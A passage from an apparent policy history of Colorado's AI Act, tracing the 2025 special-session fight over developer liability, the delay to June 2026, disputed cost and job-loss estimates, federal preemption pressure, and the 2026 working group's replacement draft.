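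### Three versions of the liability rule in one evening

The introduced bill had a safe harbor that let a developer avoid joint liability only if it proved that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to prove either that it neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically disallowed the misuse in its disclosures.

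On Sunday evening the Senate adopted an amendment from Rodriguez, L.023, with a different approach. It deleted the misuse defense and instead made a developer jointly liable only if three conditions held:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a way that the developer intended or should have anticipated.
- The deployer's own data, chosen with its own judgment, had not materially altered the output.

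It also let a defendant that paid more than its share recover from the other, and required the jury or judge to state each party's percentage of fault.

Under the third condition, the developer would not have been jointly liable if the 60-person firm had customized the software with records of its own past hires and those records had skewed the ranking. The introduced bill would have required the developer to show that the customization was a misuse. L.023 seems to have been somewhat better for developers, although it still left them exposed to liability in the most common case, in which a customer buys a product and uses it as advertised.

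The amendment lasted a few hours at most. Before the Senate completed second reading that night, Rodriguez moved to record that L.023 had not passed, and all 35 senators agreed. The journal records no reason for the motion. The vote restored the liability section as introduced, including the misuse defense.

Simon gives a different account, in which Rodriguez alarmed the industry by removing the safe harbor during the floor debate, then withdrew the amendment to try to save the compromise. The journal confirms that L.023 removed the original defense, but Simon does not mention that it added three other limits in its place. The withdrawal also left joint liability in the bill, so developers who objected to joint liability in principle had as much reason to oppose the bill on Monday morning as before.

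Baisley offered the Senate a third choice that evening, a floor amendment similar to his failed bill. It would have repealed the 2024 act and made a creator or distributor of technology liable only if it intentionally discriminated, directed discrimination or knowingly aided it. The developer in the example would have paid nothing if it had no idea its software disfavored older applicants. The amendment failed, 13 to 22. The journal lists Rodriguez among the 13, perhaps by mistake, since the amendment would have erased his own bill. The Senate then approved the bill on second reading, 23 to 12.

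There are reasonable arguments for and against making developers liable along with the firms that buy their products. A developer knows how it built and tested its product, while a 60-person firm that buys it can inspect neither the training data nor the code. If only the firm can lose a lawsuit, the developer has less reason to look for bias, and a victim may win a judgment that the firm cannot pay. But a developer usually cannot see how customers use its software, as BSA had argued about other duties in 2024. It might raise prices to cover the risk, or refuse to sell to small employers that could not pay their share of a judgment.

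### From a rewrite to a change of date

While the Senate worked on its rewrite, the House cut House Bill 25B-1008 down to a delay and gave it preliminary approval on Sunday. The new title, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025), referred to implementing consumer protections "before October 1, 2026". A delay to October would have postponed the law by about eight months. Lindstedt told Kiowa County Press that rewriting the law in a special session was difficult and that legislators could do so responsibly in the next session.

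The House bill probably weakened Rodriguez's position, because members who wanted a delay could turn to it if Senate Bill 4 failed. It set a later date than he had proposed and had sponsors in both chambers and both parties. Legislators could legally have adjourned without passing anything on AI, but the act would then have taken effect on February 1. KUNC reported that the session could not end until they had settled the matter, and likened it to a hostage situation.

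Negotiations continued through Monday afternoon without agreement. Rodriguez then told the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone". He had to ask permission to amend the bill at third reading, and the Senate granted it. His strike-below amendment, L.037, replaced the whole rewrite with the relevant sections of the 2024 act, changing the date from February 1 to June 30.

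The date probably came from the bill's title, which from the first day had covered only measures effective "no later than June 30, 2026". That was the latest start date Rodriguez could choose without changing the title. After the dispute over a bill's title in May, he may have worded this one to prevent a longer delay.

June 30 fell about seven weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session, so legislators would have a full session to revise the act and businesses would still face a deadline soon afterward. An October date would have left time for another special session over the summer.

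The delay lasted 149 days, one day short of five calendar months, so some accounts call it a four-month delay, counting only complete months, and others call it a five-month delay. The new date was only 60 days after May 1, the date Rodriguez had already accepted for the rewrite's disclosure duties.

### Who voted against the delay

The House scheduled the bill for Monday evening and passed it on Tuesday, August 26. Its Appropriations Committee advanced the bill 8 to 3, with Titone, fellow Democrat Emily Sirota and Ron Weinberg opposed, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 4* (2025). Titone and Weinberg had served on the task force. The House removed the reference to appropriations, which was unnecessary now that the bill was a simple delay, so the Senate had to agree to the change and pass the bill again.

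The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the House passed the bill 48 to 14 and the Senate passed it 29 to 3. Democrats cast all three no votes in the Senate and 12 of the 14 in the House. The bill originally had only Democratic sponsors, but most Republicans voted for it. The minority of Democrats who opposed it wanted the 2024 act to start on time.

They mainly complained that the legislature was giving in to technology companies. Representative Sheila Lieder, a Democrat from Littleton, asked whether people were free when private companies had so much power over who gets a job, medical care or a loan. Senator Julie Gonzales made a similar complaint about the lobbying but voted for the delay, and urged colleagues to keep working to hold the companies to account.

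Titone, a lead sponsor of both the 2024 act and Senate Bill 4, withdrew as a sponsor on Monday, after the rewrite became a delay, and urged members to vote no. Titone, who had also fought the delay proposed in May, said there had been "a good thing going" with the compromise and blamed the large technology companies, which, in Titone's view, wanted too much influence over the drafting and no liability. The delay gave those companies what they wanted without any concession, so Titone had little reason to sponsor it.

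The Colorado General Assembly's final act lists Lindstedt, Carter, Amabile and Frizell as sponsors, the same four who had led the industry-backed House bill. Gonzales is also listed, as is Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act.

The credit union association GoWest wrote in *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days* (2025) that "all sides begrudgingly agreed" to the delay. That fairly describes the leaders who had to end the session, but 17 legislators did not agree.

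### About 150 lobbyists

More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records that Simon quotes. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired more than one lobbyist. Colorado has 100 legislators, so the bill had about three registered lobbyists for every two legislators during the six-day session.

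The number is good evidence of how many organizations thought the bill mattered, but it does not measure the opposition, because groups on every side register lobbyists and many register only to follow a bill. An early list in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) shows the ACLU of Colorado supporting the bill and Amazon and AT&T "monitoring" it. A company that is officially monitoring a bill can still press legislators in private. Several Democrats plainly felt pressure, and KUNC described shouting in the halls outside the two chambers.

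### Did industry win?

Industry leaders treated the result as a success. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association welcomed the chance to work on practical solutions. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber thanked Rodriguez for giving businesses more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". KUNC reported that Polis and technology leaders in particular had hoped for this outcome. But the technology association had asked in May for a delay until the end of 2026, and it received less than half of that extra time.

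Simon argued that the industry had not won. The act still included the impact assessments, disclosures, appeals and enforcement powers. Businesses had gained only a few more months to prepare, with no narrower scope or new exemptions. Simon concluded that the act had proved remarkably hard to undo and that little time remained for wholesale changes.

The Colorado General Assembly's amended bill changed the act's dates and a few words of drafting style, and left every duty in place. Keeping the act intact was only a partial victory, because its author had just tried to replace it. Consumer groups lost the wider coverage, the right to see personal data and the joint liability that they had supported on August 21. Developers still had duties they disliked, but avoided the liability rule, which many of them disliked more.

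The delay was also more useful than Simon suggested. Under the February deadline, companies would have paid for assessments and notices before a new bill could pass. The June deadline gave negotiators the autumn and a full legislative session before businesses had to comply. Simon's prediction about wholesale changes proved wrong the following May, when legislators replaced the act seven weeks before the new deadline.

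## The reasons given for delay and the evidence for them

Polis, several mayors and most business groups wanted to postpone the 2024 act because they said it would strain public budgets, drive employers away and give Colorado rules that other states did not share. Opponents of delay replied that biased software would continue to affect people's jobs, loans and homes in the meantime. The evidence for these claims varied in quality, and the largest estimates of job losses were based on assumptions.

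### The cost to state and local government

Polis estimated that the act would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually" but did not break the figure down by agency or task. He wrote that agencies would need extra money in the current budget year because the act was due to take effect in February. His estimate was about 0.6 percent of the deficit that legislators met to close in August 2025.

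The Colorado General Assembly's nonpartisan analysts originally expected the act to need no new money. They reasoned in their final fiscal note that the Department of Law could absorb the extra complaints, and that other agencies could request funds later if they chose to use regulated AI. But the Judicial Department, which runs the courts and the probation service, estimated that it would need $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions in the first year, and $650,241 and 7.3 positions in the second. It assumed that the act covered any work that an electronic system did instead of a human. The analysts read the definition of AI more narrowly and did not adopt the department's estimate.

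By 2025 an estimate of zero was harder to defend. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Consumer Protections for AI Interactions* (2025) explains that most of the state's decision-making systems had followed human-programmed rules, for instance to calculate a benefit. Software makers had since added generative AI to many ordinary products that agencies used. The state's technology office was cataloging these systems and evaluating their risks, and agencies disagreed about which ones the act covered.

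Legislators had funded very little of this work. The Judicial Department asked for seven positions because its probation software assigns risk scores to people, but the budget committee funded half a position. No other agency received dedicated funding.

That half position accounts for the roughly $72,000 that analysts expected Senate Bill 25-318 to save in its first year. Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that even the original version of House Bill 25B-1008, which would have repealed most of the act, would have saved only $34,490 in the current year and $66,745 in each of the next two.

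The law could have been expensive despite these small numbers. The analysts measured changes from the budget that legislators had already approved, and assumed that it covered what agencies needed to begin complying. An agency that needed $1 million and had received nothing would therefore have shown no savings from repeal. Polis's figure presumably included unfunded costs. Both kinds of estimate can be correct, but his was about 75 times the projected annual savings from repeal, and without a breakdown nobody can check how much of the difference was justified.

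Shortly before the special session, Mayors Mike Johnston of Denver, Yemi Mobolade of Colorado Springs and Mike Coffman of Aurora also cited a figure of about $5 million in a letter to legislators. Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* quotes the letter as warning that "over $5 million will be spent implementing this law", at a time when city and state budgets were already under pressure. The quoted passage does not explain how the figure was calculated, what period it covers or whether it includes spending by cities. The mayors may have been repeating the governor's estimate, although that was "near" $5 million rather than "over" it.

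| Source of the figure | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial Department, 2024 | $673,957, then $650,241 a year later | Its own needs, on a broad reading of the act |
| Legislative analysts, 2024 | No appropriation | New money needed at once, on a narrow reading |
| Legislative analysts, 2025 | Savings of about $34,000 to $72,000 a year | Money already budgeted that a new law would free |
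| Polis, August 2025 | Nearly $5 million a year | Costs across state agencies, with no breakdown |
| Three mayors, August 2025 | Over $5 million | Unspecified |

None of the legislature's analysts had estimated the cost of the cities' own use of AI. In 2024 they discussed local governments only because district attorneys might have to investigate complaints. Representative Weinberg proposed exempting local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents, which would not have helped any of the three mayors' cities. The mayors hoped for a negotiated solution and asked for a delay only if the negotiators needed more time.

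Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the House's proposed delay to October 2026 to postpone agencies' work without changing total spending. But the date legislators eventually chose, June 30, is the last day of Colorado's fiscal year, so agencies could leave most of the cost of operating under the act to the next year's budget, although they still had to prepare beforehand.

The agencies' disagreement about which systems the act covered was probably a better argument for delay than any dollar figure. If state staff could not agree on this 15 months after Polis signed the law, a 60-person employer would have struggled too. But extra time was useful only if legislators clarified the definitions or the attorney general wrote rules.

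### Where the estimate of 40,000 lost jobs came from

The most detailed estimate of the cost to business came from the Common Sense Institute, a research organization founded by business and community leaders. It describes itself as nonpartisan and as "a leading voice for free enterprise". The institute published *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) on August 20, the day before the special session, so the study could have influenced the August votes but not the attempted delay in May.

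Common Sense Institute (2025) used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The user enters how much a policy will raise costs or reduce investment, and REMI calculates the effect on prices, jobs and incomes across the state. The results depend heavily on the user's assumptions because REMI does not estimate what a new law will cost businesses. The study gives several scenarios for this reason.

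| Assumed effect of the 2024 act | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lower state GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17 percent | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6 percent | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40 percent | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Employers spend up to $99.4 million more on human resources technology | 1,480 | $171 million |
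| Production costs rise by 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The institute took both percentages in its venture capital scenarios from a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture deals in the European Union after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. It expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and linked $292 million of venture investment to that growth. A 17 percent reduction in that investment came to about $50 million. But the GDPR covers most handling of personal data, a much broader subject than the 2024 act's, so the comparison may overstate the effect.

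The institute then applied the 40 percent reduction to the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth, which increased the estimated job losses about fortyfold. The European figure was for the money companies raised in an average venture deal, and a drop in that amount is no reason to expect the entire sector's growth to fall by the same proportion.

The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs came from a separate calculation for businesses that use AI. The researchers assumed that production costs would rise by 1 percent in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They called this "highly conservative" and said they chose it partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small increase could do serious damage. Neither reason is evidence that costs would rise by 1 percent. Under the 1 percent assumption, a hospital system with annual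 costs of $1 billion would have to spend an extra $10 million a year because of this law.

The assumption also applied to whole industries, including firms that made no covered decisions with AI, and insurers and banks that the act would have counted as compliant under other rules. For human resources, the institute estimated that up to $99.4 million in added costs would lead to 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. At the same ratio, 40,000 lost jobs would correspond to about $2.7 billion in assumed added costs. The comparison is rough because industries differ in how many people they employ per dollar spent.

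The study's list of 31 examples treats choosing which ads to show people and setting prices on shopping sites as consequential decisions, although neither would normally fall within the act's eight fields. Its summary puts lost personal income at $8.9 billion, but in the detailed results that figure is for lost business sales, and lost personal income is $4.1 billion. The researchers acknowledged that they had generally left out effects on consumers, so the study could not show whether the act's costs would exceed its benefits.

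The figures remained in use after legislators replaced the act. *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article that the Colorado Chamber reposted, warned that "by one estimate" the law had put $5.5 billion in GDP and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. Those numbers match the scenario with the assumed 40 percent reduction for the technology sector.

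### Did companies leave because of the law?

In April 2026 the Colorado Chamber published a list of 98 companies that had left the state or chosen another one for a project since 2019, taking 13,607 jobs with them. The list begins five years before the AI Act, and The Colorado Sun found that some of the cases had little to do with Colorado policy. Denver-based cheesemaker Leprino Foods had closed a plant in California and moved production to Texas. The solar manufacturer Meyer Burger had dropped plans for a factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt.

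The state's economic development office responded that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 under its main tax incentive and were expected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. That figure is also limited, because it counts only projected jobs at subsidized companies. Neither total isolates the effect of the AI Act.

The Chamber's survey evidence was similarly general. Steamboat Pilot's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019* reports that 34 percent of businesses said they were unlikely to invest in Colorado, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The increase suggests that confidence had fallen, but businesses also complained about the cost of living and the total amount of regulation. Colorado's CNBC ranking among states for business does not closely follow the law's history either. It fell to 11th in 2023, before the act passed, and to 16th in 2024,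 then returned to 11th in 2025.

About 230 business and technology leaders signed an open letter the same month warning that investors saw Colorado as less predictable and less competitive. They also objected to land-use restrictions and the tone of public debate. The signers had heard from investors directly, but many had opposed the AI law from the start. Polis also signed the letter, though he later disputed the broader claim that Colorado was in decline, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, according to PYMNTS.

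One large company seemed to provide a clearer example. Goodland reported in *Polis Backs New AI Framework To Replace Controversial 2024 Law* that a multibillion-dollar technology company had recently decided to leave Colorado, and that it had cited the AI rules as a concern and compared them to the European Union's. The description fits Palantir, which makes data analysis software for customers including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Palantir announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

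Palantir announced its move to Miami in a single sentence on X that gave no reason. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) found that the company's new official address was a shared office in Aventura, north of Miami.

The comparison with Europe came from Palantir's annual report. Complete Colorado (2026), in an opinion article that treats the law as a warning sign, quotes the company as writing that the Colorado act "mirrors language and several provisions appearing in the EU AIA" (the EU's AI Act). The quoted sentence does not connect the act to the company's headquarters. Public companies routinely tell investors about laws that might affect them, and in the same report Palantir discussed California's privacy rules, several European laws and protests at its offices.

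The protests are at least as plausible an explanation for Palantir's move from Denver as the AI law. Activists had demonstrated repeatedly at its headquarters there over its work with ICE, according to the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm*. A critic of Palantir interviewed by CBS News doubted that the company had left for any single reason, and mentioned both the protests and the AI law. Moving would not have exempted Palantir from the law, which applied to developers and deployers doing business in Colorado wherever they were based.

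The move, the Chamber's list and the open letter all came after legislators voted for the delay in August 2025, so they cannot explain that vote. They could have influenced the 2026 negotiations.

### The harm from waiting

The case against delay depended on how often automated systems made unfair decisions. According to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*, consumer groups pointed to the risk that AI could discriminate in employment, medical treatment, banking, insurance and education. Measuring actual harm in Colorado would have been difficult because businesses had no general duty to tell people that they used such software, which the act was supposed to change.

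Research from outside the Colorado debate shows that the risk of bias in AI résumé screening was real. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) attached different names to more than 500 résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with women in only 11 percent. The experiment isolated the effect of a name but did not measure how often employers rejected real applicants because of it.

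*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a hospital that used software to select patients for extra care. The software scored patients by their predicted medical spending. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This disparity could arise without anyone intending it, and a review that compared outcomes by race could have found it.

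Evidence from lending is more mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent credit risk. For one large class of loans, the gap was similar at online and traditional lenders, so software had not removed the disparity and returning the decisions to humans would not have done so either.

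None of these studies shows how much harm a five-month delay would cause. Discrimination remained illegal under other laws throughout, but people certainly lost information and a way to respond. If the 60-person employer had hired in March 2026, rejected applicants would have had a right to reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal under the original start date, but not under the June one. The employer might also have put off the reviews that could have revealed a biased ranking. The harm would have grown with each further postponement, and nobody ever received a notice or an appeal under the 2024 act.

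### A patchwork, or a single outlier?

Matching laws in other states would have eased Polis's concern about a patchwork of state rules, but Connecticut's bill died in May 2024 and similar bills then failed in two larger states. California's Assembly Bill 2930, on discrimination by automated decision tools, stalled at the end of the 2024 session. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed House Bill 2094, which would have regulated high-risk AI systems in much the same way as Colorado's law. The 2024 veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 is better known but is a weaker comparison, because that bill concerned catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

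In 2025 no other state had passed a law like the Colorado act, so companies faced unusual duties in one state rather than conflicting versions of the act in many. That made it more plausible that some businesses would prefer to invest elsewhere, but it weakened the claim that Colorado was adding to a confusing mix of similar state laws.

Other rules did overlap with Colorado's. As Palantir told its investors, California's privacy agency finalized regulations in September 2025 that included consumer rights over automated decision-making, with compliance deadlines running to April 2030. A company operating nationally would have had to prepare for some similar rules even if Colorado had repealed its law.

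Delay could reduce the differences between states only if, in the meantime, other states adopted compatible laws or Congress set a national standard. None of the more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress passed, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count cited by Colorado Politics. By late September 2025, members of the next Congress had introduced more than 120, all still pending. After Colorado replaced its act, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) still described AI regulation as "fragmenting".

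### Congress's failed moratorium and Trump's order

Some Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had agreed on national rules. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that became H.R. 1. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a version in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Supporters of federal preemption tried again with the annual defense bill in December and failed.

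On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that did not comply. It singled out Colorado's act, claiming that the ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

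That claim overstated the act's reach, since the act covered only unlawful disparities and did not require equal results for every group. The concern had some basis, because a cautious company might still have adjusted accurate scores to reduce its legal risk. But existing discrimination law gave cautious employers a similar incentive.

The order also could not repeal a state law by itself. Even some Republican governors had doubts about it. Ron DeSantis of Florida argued that only Congress could override the states, and Spencer Cox of Utah worried about federal interference with the states' power to regulate AI. Attorney General Weiser had threatened in November to go to court if the administration adopted a draft of the order.

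The dates show how much of Colorado's retreat this pressure could explain.

| Step in Colorado | Federal position at the time | Could federal pressure explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to amend, June 13, 2024 | No moratorium proposal or order | No |
| Attempted delay, May 5 and 6, 2025 | House Republicans published the moratorium text on May 11 | Not the moratorium itself |
| Delay to June 30, 2026, passed August 26, 2025 | The Senate had rejected the moratorium; the order was more than three months away | At most a small part |
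| Working group convened, October 2025 | The order was two months away | Not the order |
| Replacement text and law, March to May 2026 | The order was in force | Yes, in part |

The table cannot rule out that people anticipated federal action. Trump had made clear since returning to office in January 2025 that he wanted less AI regulation. His administration's AI action plan, published that July, suggested steering AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, though it also said Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws. Legislators could have considered this in August. But Polis and the mayors cited the budget, business costs and the approaching deadline, all of which would have existed without the plan.

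Federal tax policy contributed more directly to the August delay than federal AI policy did, because H.R. 1 prompted the special session. Without that session, the February date would have stayed in place until at least January.

By December the threat to broadband funding was part of the discussion. Polis told Colorado Politics that he was encouraged by the working group's efforts to agree on a bill that would suit Colorado and avoid losing the money. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that state leaders still wanted to fix their law and had not accepted Trump's demand to stop regulating. The order gave Polis another reason to seek a replacement for the law, which the working group was already trying to write.

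## The working group and its replacement draft of March 2026

Polis convened the working group by letter on October 13, 2025, seven weeks after the special session. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* quotes his request for "evidence-based policy solutions" that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity, encourage growth and match national standards. He told members to study the laws of other states, including California, and to consider enforcement together with the duties on developers and deployers. "Colorado should not go it alone," he wrote, a concern he had also raised when he signed the 2024 act.

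### A smaller group without legislators

The task force had 26 members, including four legislators and several lobbyists. The working group had no legislators and barred lobbyists, though organizations that lobby, including the Colorado Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association, took part. The Gazette reported 19 members plus two without votes, while The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* reported 18. The members came from three blocs: developers of AI, companies and agencies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. Only five had served on the task force.

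The five holdovers included the Chamber's president, Loren Furman, and Anaya Robinson of the state ACLU. Newer members included Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, a nonprofit, and Roger Gose, the technology director of the Garfield County school district, who also represented an association of school executives. Another member, Adam Burrows, had co-founded Range Ventures, a Denver venture capital firm that presented to the task force in October 2024.

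Polis hired a professional facilitator to run the talks. Furman said she had suggested one a year earlier, and the Chamber had proposed a mediated group in August. The idea may not have been the Chamber's alone. In Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a law firm's podcast, Senator Rodriguez recalled that civil society groups and some technology companies had agreed, around the time of the special session, that they needed an outside facilitator.

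The group first met on October 16 and then met about once a week for two to two and a half hours. Furman called the schedule "aggressive" and said she would support another delay of the 2024 act if the talks failed. Burrows and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, carried proposals between the business and consumer sides. "We were pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," Burrows recalled in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*.

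Burrows said liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours. Weekly meetings from October to mid-March would have totaled only about 50 hours, so members probably did much of the bargaining outside them, even though the pace picked up in January. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* lists liability, appeals and several key definitions as the issues that occupied members in those last months.

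The group postponed its final vote several times. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that one late dispute was whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely. Members were still negotiating on the night of Monday, March 16, and Furman suggested another postponement. Polis announced an agreement the next day.

### What privacy gained and what it cost

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had posted its presentations, meeting summaries, handouts and draft recommendations online, but the working group's meetings were "not fully open to the public", according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*.

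Meeting in private, without elected officials, probably made it easier to trade one provision for another. The task force had seen that several provisions could change only together, and such trades are hard to make in public. State officials could not easily take back the five changes they had publicly promised in June 2024. In a private meeting, a consumer advocate could offer to give up impact assessments in return for human review, then withdraw the offer if industry refused, without having told allies about the concession. Polis gave a different reason for leaving out elected officials. He wanted people who knew the subject to write the framework.

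Because the talks were private, outsiders also could not see who had proposed a provision or what the group had received for it. The exemption for hospitals, for example, affected every patient in Colorado, and members settled it in the last days of the talks. Patients, legislators and companies outside the group could not comment on the text until March 17, eight weeks before the legislative session ended. Coltrain and Klamann described the group as small and "cloistered" by design, and noted that the lobbyists and legislators who would now take up its work had not taken part in the deliberations.

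### Which systems and decisions the draft covered

The 13-page text from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group was labeled "Version: KILO". K is the eleventh letter of the alphabet, so there were probably ten earlier versions.

The draft replaced "high-risk artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. The new term covered any technology that processes personal information and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or prediction, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The technology did not have to involve AI. A program that awarded job applicants five points for each year of experience would have qualified. The state's older systems for calculating benefits, which follow rules that people wrote, probably would have qualified too.

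The duties applied only to "covered ADMT", meaning ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision. The output had to meet two conditions:

- It was more than a trivial factor in the decision.
- It affected the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying people, or by limiting the choices available.

Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) called this a higher bar than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", which an output could meet if it was merely capable of altering a decision. The act could therefore have covered a score that a manager read and disregarded, but the draft probably would not have.

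BSA, the software association, had asked the task force for a similar test, which outsiders would have struggled to check. The working group reduced that problem by listing ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome. An employer that interviewed the 20 top-ranked applicants could hardly have argued that the ranking made no difference. The draft also let the attorney general write rules with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. But an employer could still have decided privately that its software had no material influence, the danger the Public Interest Coalition had warned of.

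The group reduced the fields of consequential decisions from eight to seven by removing legal services. It also excluded advertising, search results, product recommendations and routine matters such as scheduling and customer service. Its exclusion of fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering checks addressed the banks' May 2025 complaint about notices for blocked payments. The draft kept the exception for narrow procedural tasks, which Consumer Reports had criticized, but limited it to tasks that neither produce a prediction or inference about a person nor contribute to a consequential decision.

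The draft exempted a general chatbot only if nobody had marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibited that use. Senate Bill 25-318 had apparently let a developer qualify by meeting either condition, so the new wording closed a gap. But the draft did not specify whose intention counted. An employer that broke a chatbot's terms by asking it to rank résumés plainly intended that use, but could still have claimed to owe applicants nothing because the chatbot was exempt.

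### Notices, correction and human review

The draft required deployers to give a clear and conspicuous notice that they used covered ADMT for consequential decisions. They could do this with a public posting or a link near the point where people applied. The 2024 act would have required them to give each person a description of the system and the decision.

After an adverse decision, the deployer had 30 days to send the person:

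- a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it;
- a simple way to ask for more, including the product's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data;
- instructions for requesting personal data and correcting material errors;
- information on how to ask for human review, "if available".

The draft's biggest change from the 2024 act was to require only a description of an adverse decision and the technology's part in it, instead of the principal reasons for the decision. A rejected tenant might have learned that a screening score contributed to the landlord's decision without learning what had lowered the score. Federal credit law would still have required lenders to give reasons, and the draft let them combine the two notices. The draft also required the attorney general to consult the public and write rules on the content of the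 notices by December 31, 2026, and those rules might have made the notices more informative.

The right to correction let people fix factual errors, such as a wrong date of birth, including errors in the data used to produce a score. It did not cover opinions, predictions or the scores themselves.

Members defined human review more carefully than the 2024 act had. The reviewer needed training, the authority to overturn the decision and knowledge of the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer also had to consider the relevant evidence and could not default to that output. But the draft offered this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it did not define. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* pointed out that the wording did not guarantee anyone a review. Some companies and educational institutions, however,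 had feared that appeals under the 2024 act would take up most of their staff, according to The Sum & Substance.

The draft gave hospitals and insurers much of what they wanted. It exempted health care providers and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. They still had to tell patients in general terms that they used advanced technologies, and to explain decisions on eligibility for financial assistance. The draft treated insurers as compliant if they followed Colorado's existing rules on algorithms, again except as employers. Health care and insurance remained on the list of seven fields, but these exemptions left few businesses in either with the full duties toward patients and policyholders.

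### Developers and the division of fault

A developer had to give its customers much of the information that the 2024 act required: intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It also had to notify them of material updates and keep records for three years. These duties applied only when the developer had sold, marketed or configured the product for consequential decisions. A developer no longer had to describe how it had tested for discrimination or checked its data sources for bias.

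The August deal had collapsed over joint and several liability, so how to divide damages was probably the hardest issue. The group agreed to divide liability by relative fault and create no new joint liability. Under the draft, a developer would be responsible only if the customer had used the product as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, and the product had materially influenced the decision.

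In the earlier example of a $1 million award against a developer and a nearly insolvent employer, the applicants would have received $700,000, because the developer would not have had to cover the $300,000 that the employer could not pay.

Even the developer's $600,000 share was uncertain, because existing discrimination laws may not apply to software vendors. The draft provided that a developer "may be held liable for a violation of existing law". A court could have read this as extending those laws to vendors, which would have been a gain for consumer groups. It could also have read the provision as preserving whatever liability vendors already had, which could have left the applicants with only the employer's $100,000.

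The draft also voided contract terms under which one party promised to cover liability for the other's discrimination, though either party could still buy insurance. Without this rule, a large vendor could have required its small customers to pay the vendor's share of a judgment, undermining the division of liability by fault. The Sum & Substance reported that the framework left contract terms between the two sides enforceable, which was true of most terms but not of these.

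### Enforcement and the start date

Only the attorney general could enforce the draft's duties, and individuals would gain no new right to sue. The attorney general would have to notify a business of a violation and allow 90 days to fix it. A business that did so would face no civil penalty, though the state could still seek a court order requiring it to prevent further violations. Businesses that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law would have no right to this grace period.

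The draft contained a right to cure, although the Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the right had been a sticking point and that the group had left it out. The newspaper may have confused the right with an expiry date for it, which the draft lacked and Rodriguez later wanted.

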